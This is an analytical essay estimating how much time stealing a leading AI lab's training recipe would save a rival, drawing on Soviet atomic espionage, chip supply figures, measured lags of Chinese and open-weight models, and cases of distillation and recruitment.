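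A rival trying to keep up with an AI lab would need new information repeatedly, so a spy who stays at the lab is worth more than a single theft. The Soviets, by contrast, could have built their bomb from what Fuchs gave them in June 1945, although he and his colleagues reported over several years.

### Other people's machines

A recipe also depends on the systems it was written for. The code may call tools that exist only inside the lab, and the data may be too large to copy unnoticed. Engineers may have chosen settings to suit a particular chip or network. Montgomery expects digital technologies to spread more easily than earlier ones, but he expects recipients to have the same trouble using them. Training code that depends on a particular kind of data center is closely parallel to his example of Urenco's plans, which depended on good workshops nearby.

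Chinese developers who train on Chinese chips would have to adapt a stolen recipe written for Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs, and that this can change the training techniques developers use. Developers adapting a recipe would at least get quick feedback, unlike those trying to make up for a shortage of chips.

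One of China's largest AI data centers shows how serious the shortage could be. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. The largest American sites are several times bigger.

A single site can't represent a country, and Chinese companies use foreign chips as well. Huawei's production is also limited, however. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it to use as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total output:

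2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220 times

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times

So the gap in computing power would shrink by only about half, even though the gap in memory shrinks by 85%. Nvidia sells its chips to many customers, so no single American lab has anything like that advantage. But a Chinese developer that relied on Huawei's chips would probably run short of compute long before it ran out of ideas to steal. A rival with access to Nvidia's chips would not have this problem.

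### A few ideas, or scale?

According to a 2021 argument that drew on the Soviet case, the value of AI espionage depends on what drives AI progress. Under the *scaling hypothesis*, existing methods can produce AI that transforms society if developers make the models large enough. If that is right, leaders are ahead mainly because they have more chips and money, and there is no AI equivalent of the implosion design to steal. If progress instead depends on a few abstract insights, a spy could help a rival enormously by passing on a few pages.

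The argument is also compatible with something in between. The roughly 10,000 pages that reached Moscow contained basic ideas and a lot of engineering detail, and spies on AI projects could send the same kind of material. Even Gwern Branwen, a prominent advocate of the scaling hypothesis, warned anyone copying such work to "never underestimate the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes."

Mertens and colleagues provide the best test so far. They used a statistical model to divide each AI model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, into four parts:

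log-odds of a correct answer = compute + shared methods + the developer's own methods + the individual model

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so the gain from a better method can be expressed as the extra compute that would have the same effect. The last column below is calculated from the 0.79 estimate, for a model that would otherwise score 50%.

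| Source of improvement | Equivalent increase in compute | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods, from the first to the last period | 7.5 times | 67% |
| Largest advantage of one developer over small developers | 61 times | 80% |
| Actual growth in the top models' compute | About 5,000 times | 95% |

For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. This supports the scaling hypothesis and suggests that a stolen recipe alone would not put a rival in the lead.

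Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, and companies' own methods contributed about as much to the savings as shared ones. A rival with few chips may therefore gain the most from a stolen recipe, because better methods can make up for some of the compute it lacks. This fits the suggestion made in 2021 that controls on chips and controls on information could reinforce each other. The nuclear precedent was the American attempt to corner the world's uranium, which might have worked better if spies had not told the Soviets how to use plutonium.

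The details of a recipe also seem to matter more than a company's general approach. Among models from the same company, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were about 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of that gap may come from models built for special purposes. But if much of it comes from choices made for individual models, a thief would need the full recipe for a good model rather than a summary of how the company works.

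The study probably understates the value of methods at the frontier. It calculated compute from model size and the amount of data, so a technique that made a much larger training run possible would count as scale. Its data also end in March 2025, before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI doing research, which produces better methods but also consumes compute, so it doesn't clearly support either side of the 2021 argument. The middle possibility now looks most realistic, in which leading labs hold a large and growing stock of engineering improvements that a thief can use only with enough chips.

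### Objections to the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI and sorted them by subject: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and safety rules within countries. Estimating the time that stolen information saves is not one of those subjects. Toby Ord's 2022 study of the Manhattan Project comes closest. Ord concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. The Soviet case strongly supports the claim about leaks, but the claim about rivals holds only for those with enough compute.

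Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons point out that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon is a physical object with one purpose. Private companies lead AI research, progress is faster and less predictable, and governments disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, help people avoid repeating failed policies, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026 took a similar view, and its organizers called the analogy "informative and incomplete."

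Hatz's defense works well for policy ideas but less well for estimates of delay. A failed treaty can offer lessons for AI even if the technologies have little in common. But the number of years that espionage saved the Soviet Union is a poor guide to AI delays unless the same factors limit progress in both cases, and mostly they don't. Plutonium production determined the date of the Soviet test, whereas an AI developer could be waiting for chips, a better recipe, or the results of its own experiments.

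An even more basic difficulty is that AI development has no clear finishing date. Historians can date the first Soviet bomb to the day, but Panda thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment," because it improves step by step while companies and armies gradually adopt it. Anyone estimating the delay that remains after a theft therefore has to choose an endpoint first, such as the day the rival's model matches the scores of the model whose recipe the rival stole.

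## How long a delay would remain after an AI recipe was stolen?

A rival that already had enough chips could plausibly match a leading lab's newest model two to five months after stealing the recipe, instead of about six months without it. A rival that still had to get the chips might need more than a year with or without the recipe. These estimates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much time a stolen recipe saves. Thieves have taken information from AI companies, but there is no public evidence that this helped a rival build a model sooner.

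### How far behind followers are now

Any estimate of the remaining delay depends on how long the rival would take without the theft. The best available figure for that is the lag between leading and following developers. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the most capable models of the time. CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

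Other measurements cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and the best of which are mostly Chinese. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists three more results, including one from a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

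| Measured by | Published or tested | Follower | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Best open-weight models | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
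| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The May figure of four months may be too low. Epoch AI also found that open models were 8 points behind on its index, which combines many tests into one score. By Epoch AI's calculation, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The two figures can differ because scores jump when new models are released. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by almost two points five months earlier, so Moonshot had still not matched it.

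Six months is a reasonable figure for late 2026. It is close to the average for 2023 through the end of 2025, when Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The lag reflects chip supply and release timing as well as know-how. Chinese developers have fewer chips than the leading American labs, so they would probably be behind even with the same methods. Each company also chooses when to release a model, and one that tests for longer will look slower.

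The measured delay also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found that open models were eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, but four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, on purpose or by accident. GLM-5.2 was also further behind on a private test. It solved 75% of the problems on a public software test, compared with 90% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a private test that CAISI wrote, the scores were 42% and 80%.

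Leading labs also have unreleased models. If a rival stole the recipe for one, the public lag would understate how long the rival would otherwise have needed to match it. For example, if the lab planned to release the model in three months, a rival that normally catches up six months after a release would have needed nine months without the theft.

Followers have already learned from the leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff and training on their models' answers, and some may have stolen recipes. The six months is therefore how long a rival takes with this help but without another theft. A rival with no help would probably take longer.

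### Carrying over the Soviet percentages

Espionage saved the Soviet Union between nothing and 43% of the time its crash program would otherwise have taken, depending on whose estimate one accepts. The simplest way to get an AI figure is to take the same percentage off the AI lag:

residual delay = lag × (1 − share saved)

| Soviet time saved | Share saved | Left of an 8-month lag | Left of a 6-month lag |
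|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8 months | 6 months |
| Half a year | 11% | 7.1 months | 5.3 months |
| 2 years | 33% | 5.3 months | 4.0 months |
| 3 years | 43% | 4.6 months | 3.4 months |

The Soviet dates best fit an estimate that stolen information saved the program half a year to two years. A proportional saving would leave an AI follower six months behind with a delay of about four to five months.

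This estimate is weak because a percentage doesn't account for the reason for the lag. The Soviet percentages are fairly small because the project was waiting for plutonium, which the spies could not supply. If an AI developer were three years behind only because it had no chips, taking off 43% would imply that a stolen recipe saved more than 15 months, when it might save nothing. If a developer had plenty of chips but lacked one important method, a theft might remove nearly all of its lag.

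The Soviet Union was also building its first bomb and the industry to make it. Z.ai and Moonshot have each trained a series of large models, so they are more like a country working on its fifth bomb. That experience means they need less help to use a stolen recipe, but it also leaves them less to learn from it.

### Adding up the steps

A better method is to list what the rival still has to do. It needs to get enough chips, prepare a recipe, fix the failures that appear when it runs the recipe at full size, and train the model. It can prepare the recipe while it waits for the chips, so:

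time = getting chips or preparing the recipe, whichever takes longer + fixing failures + training

The numbers in the table are invented, though the first column adds up to the measured lag of six months.

| Step, in months | Chips in hand, no theft | Chips in hand, theft | No chips, no theft | No chips, theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting chips | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Preparing the recipe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 1 |
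| Fixing failures | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Training | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 14 |

Stealing the recipe saves a rival with chips three and a half months out of six, or 58%. It saves a rival without chips two weeks out of more than 14 months, or 3%. The rival without chips needs longer to prepare its own recipe, because experiments also take chips, but it finishes the recipe long before its chips arrive.

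If a rival already has the chips, most of the remaining delay is training time. The training run would take a month and a half even if AI agents adapted the recipe and fixed every failure instantly. With half as many chips, the same run would take three months, which would raise the rival's total delay after the theft from two and a half months to four.

The result for the rival without chips depends on the assumption that the stolen recipe needs as much compute as the rival's own. Mertens and colleagues found that developers differ widely in how efficiently they use compute, so this assumption could easily be wrong. Suppose the stolen recipe needs only half as much compute, and the rival's chips arrive at a steady rate over the 12 months. The rival would have enough chips after six months and could finish after eight, so the theft would save six and a half months. A recipe that needs more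 chips than the rival will ever have would save no time. For a rival that is short of chips, the efficiency of the stolen recipe therefore matters more than how quickly its engineers can get the code running.

Moonshot's plans give a rough idea of the effect of losing chips. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, reports that such chips were decisive for developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a license to supply American chips to a foreign data center that offers Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. That is less than 1% of the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

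According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The figures are a forecast and come from unnamed people familiar with the company. But they concern one developer that would have the same staff and methods either way, so they come closer than the lags do to isolating the effect of chips. Losing the chips would add at least six months per model, as much as the entire lag that a stolen recipe could remove.

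### What forecasters expect a theft to save

The largest estimate comes from Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that stealing American labs' methods would help China at least as much as a computing cluster ten times larger. He reasoned that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, and that American labs would be years ahead if they kept their methods secret.

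That calculation depends heavily on the size of the lead:

advantage from methods = 10^(0.5 × lead in years)

A two-year lead gives a factor of 10, a four-year lead gives 100, and a six-month lead gives only 1.8. If followers' methods are no further behind than their models, a stolen recipe is now worth much less than Aschenbrenner expected. However, he also predicted that the most important methods would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. A short lag could mean that he was right about the leaks or that Chinese researchers found the methods themselves.

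The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects theft to help less. In its "AI 2027" scenario, China steals both methods and finished models but stays behind. The group's *Why America Wins* puts the lag at three to six months through 2028 and explains that "in the end, it all comes down to compute." This direct estimate of the delay remaining after repeated thefts is close to both illustrative estimates, but it is based on the forecasters' judgment about chip supplies. The scenario gives no figure for how far behind China would be without the thefts, so the time saved is unknown.

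According to Fortune (2025), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with extremely strict controls on chip exports. He pointed out that DeepSeek had invented some of its methods itself. Allen did not estimate the effect of theft, but if rivals can always catch up within two years, a theft can't save them more than two years.

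Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States and its allies have a commanding lead in AI and one in which China is close behind. The outcome depends on whether the American government tightens controls on chips and stops Chinese labs from training on American models' answers. Anthropic sells such models and would gain from both policies. The scenarios also combine the two policies, so they don't show how much of the lead each would protect.

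*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) mathematically models whether countries could check that everyone was keeping to a pause in AI development. The model includes a follower six months behind the leader. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly through "diffusion", or what it learns from the leader.

With no diffusion, the follower would need 71% of the leader's research capacity to stay six months behind. Its own research is equal to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. The model takes the square root of compute, so that is about 13% of the leader's research capacity:

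share from diffusion = (0.71 − 0.13) ÷ 0.71 ≈ 82%

So about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader. If that is realistic, transferred information mainly stops the follower from falling further behind, and the follower could be benefiting a great deal even if its measured lag stays at six months.

But the model doesn't show that diffusion is so important, because it assumes that the follower keeps pace and attributes to diffusion whatever the follower's own research can't explain. If Chinese developers get more from their chips than the model assumes, diffusion's share is smaller.

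The model also suggests why a theft might not close the gap completely. In a version where diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress, a follower that starts six months behind needs 9.1 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped work. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own research, which a shortage of compute slows down.

### Thefts, copied answers and new recruits

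The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes two cases of actual or alleged theft of AI secrets. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems worked. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Neither case has a known effect on when any rival finished a model. Nobody has publicly identified a model that used what the OpenAI intruder saw, so there is no finishing date to compare. Without a measured effect from a known theft, estimates of the remaining delay rely more on forecasts.

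There is more evidence about *distillation*, or training a model on another model's answers. Distillation is generally legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competitors. In 2024, for example, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

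Distillation can also happen on a much larger scale. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3.

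People who know the subject disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, data and model design. Neither side estimated its effect in months.

A good estimate of how much distillation saves would not settle how much a stolen recipe saves. A recipe explains how to build a model, whereas distillation uses the model's answers, which only show a rival what it can do. A model trained on another's answers may also learn some skills much better than others. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation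 as a possible reason. A rival with the recipe, the data and the chips could train all of the original model's skills.

Autumn 2026 may show the reverse case, in which a developer loses access to information, because American companies got better at blocking distillation. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it missed that date partly because of the new safeguards and hoped to finish by the end of the year. This suggests that losing access to American models' answers contributed to a delay of at least a month.

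But a delay at Z.ai or Moonshot would not show what the lost answers had been worth, because too much else changed at the same time. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai released that month, so it would have been harder to train anyway. The chip rule also took effect in November and could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the government and the American companies as clamping down together. Developers also look for substitutes. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

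Recruiting experienced people is easier to date. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, Meta set up a new AI lab with many researchers from competitors, who began working together that summer. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 155.3 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. Meta, which also had plenty of chips, therefore needed roughly nine months with its experienced recruits to get within about two months of the frontier.

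Those nine months are longer than the two and a half months in the illustration, even though people bring judgment that a recipe doesn't contain. This may partly be because Meta was building a team and its own methods, whereas a thief would only be trying to reproduce a model. The recruits also could not legally bring their former employers' code. Meta's old team might have produced an equally good model by April, or it might have needed another year, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of the recruits either.

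None of these cases shows how much time a theft of training methods saved. Historians of the Soviet bomb could use the recipients' own papers, such as Kurchatov's memoranda, but the companies accused of copying American models have published nothing comparable.

### What a few months are worth

METR found in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a rival is a certain number of months behind, the leader's models can handle tasks that are longer by this factor:

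factor = 2^(delay in months ÷ 3.6)

A six-month delay reduces the length of tasks a model can manage by a factor of 2^1.67, or about 3.2. METR's figure for the best public models is 27 hours, so a model six months behind would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours.

| Situation | Delay | Factor | Rival's task length when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, chips in hand | 2.5 months | 1.6 | 17 hours |
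| Theft, highest Soviet percentage | 3.4 months | 1.9 | 14 hours |
| No theft | 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| Theft, no chips | 14 months | 15 | Under 2 hours |

If the rival already has the chips, the theft doubles the length of the tasks its models can do at that point. The last row is the least certain because it assumes the present rate has held for more than a year.

The same delay looks smaller on other measures. On Epoch AI's index, six months corresponds to about 7 points, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many customers would accept a model that far behind if it were cheap enough. The difference would matter more to a government looking for flaws in another country's software, since the side with the better model may find them first.

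A shorter lead could also matter for safety. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to two years would give the leading country a reasonable margin for making very advanced AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would give it none. On that view, a theft that cut the lead from six months to two and a half would remove most of the time the leader could spend on precautions.

The gain from a single theft is temporary, however. Suppose a rival with chips steals the recipe for the leader's newest model on 1 January and matches that model in mid-March. The rival is then two and a half months behind instead of the usual six. But it has no recipe for anything the leader developed after 1 January, and without one it needs six months to match each new model. It won't match the leader's January work until July, when it will be six months behind again. The theft will have narrowed the gap for three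 and a half months.

A rival that stole every new recipe could stay two and a half months behind for as long as the thefts continued. If it learned enough from one recipe to improve its own research, it would keep part of the gain even after the thefts stopped. The Soviet designers did this when they used measurements from the copied bomb to build a better one.

A short delay is more valuable to the leader when progress is faster. If the length of tasks AI can complete began doubling every 1.8 months, the leader's AI could handle tasks 2.6 times as long as those of a rival two and a half months behind, instead of 1.6 times. The rival would still need a month and a half for training unless it got more chips or found a way to use less compute.
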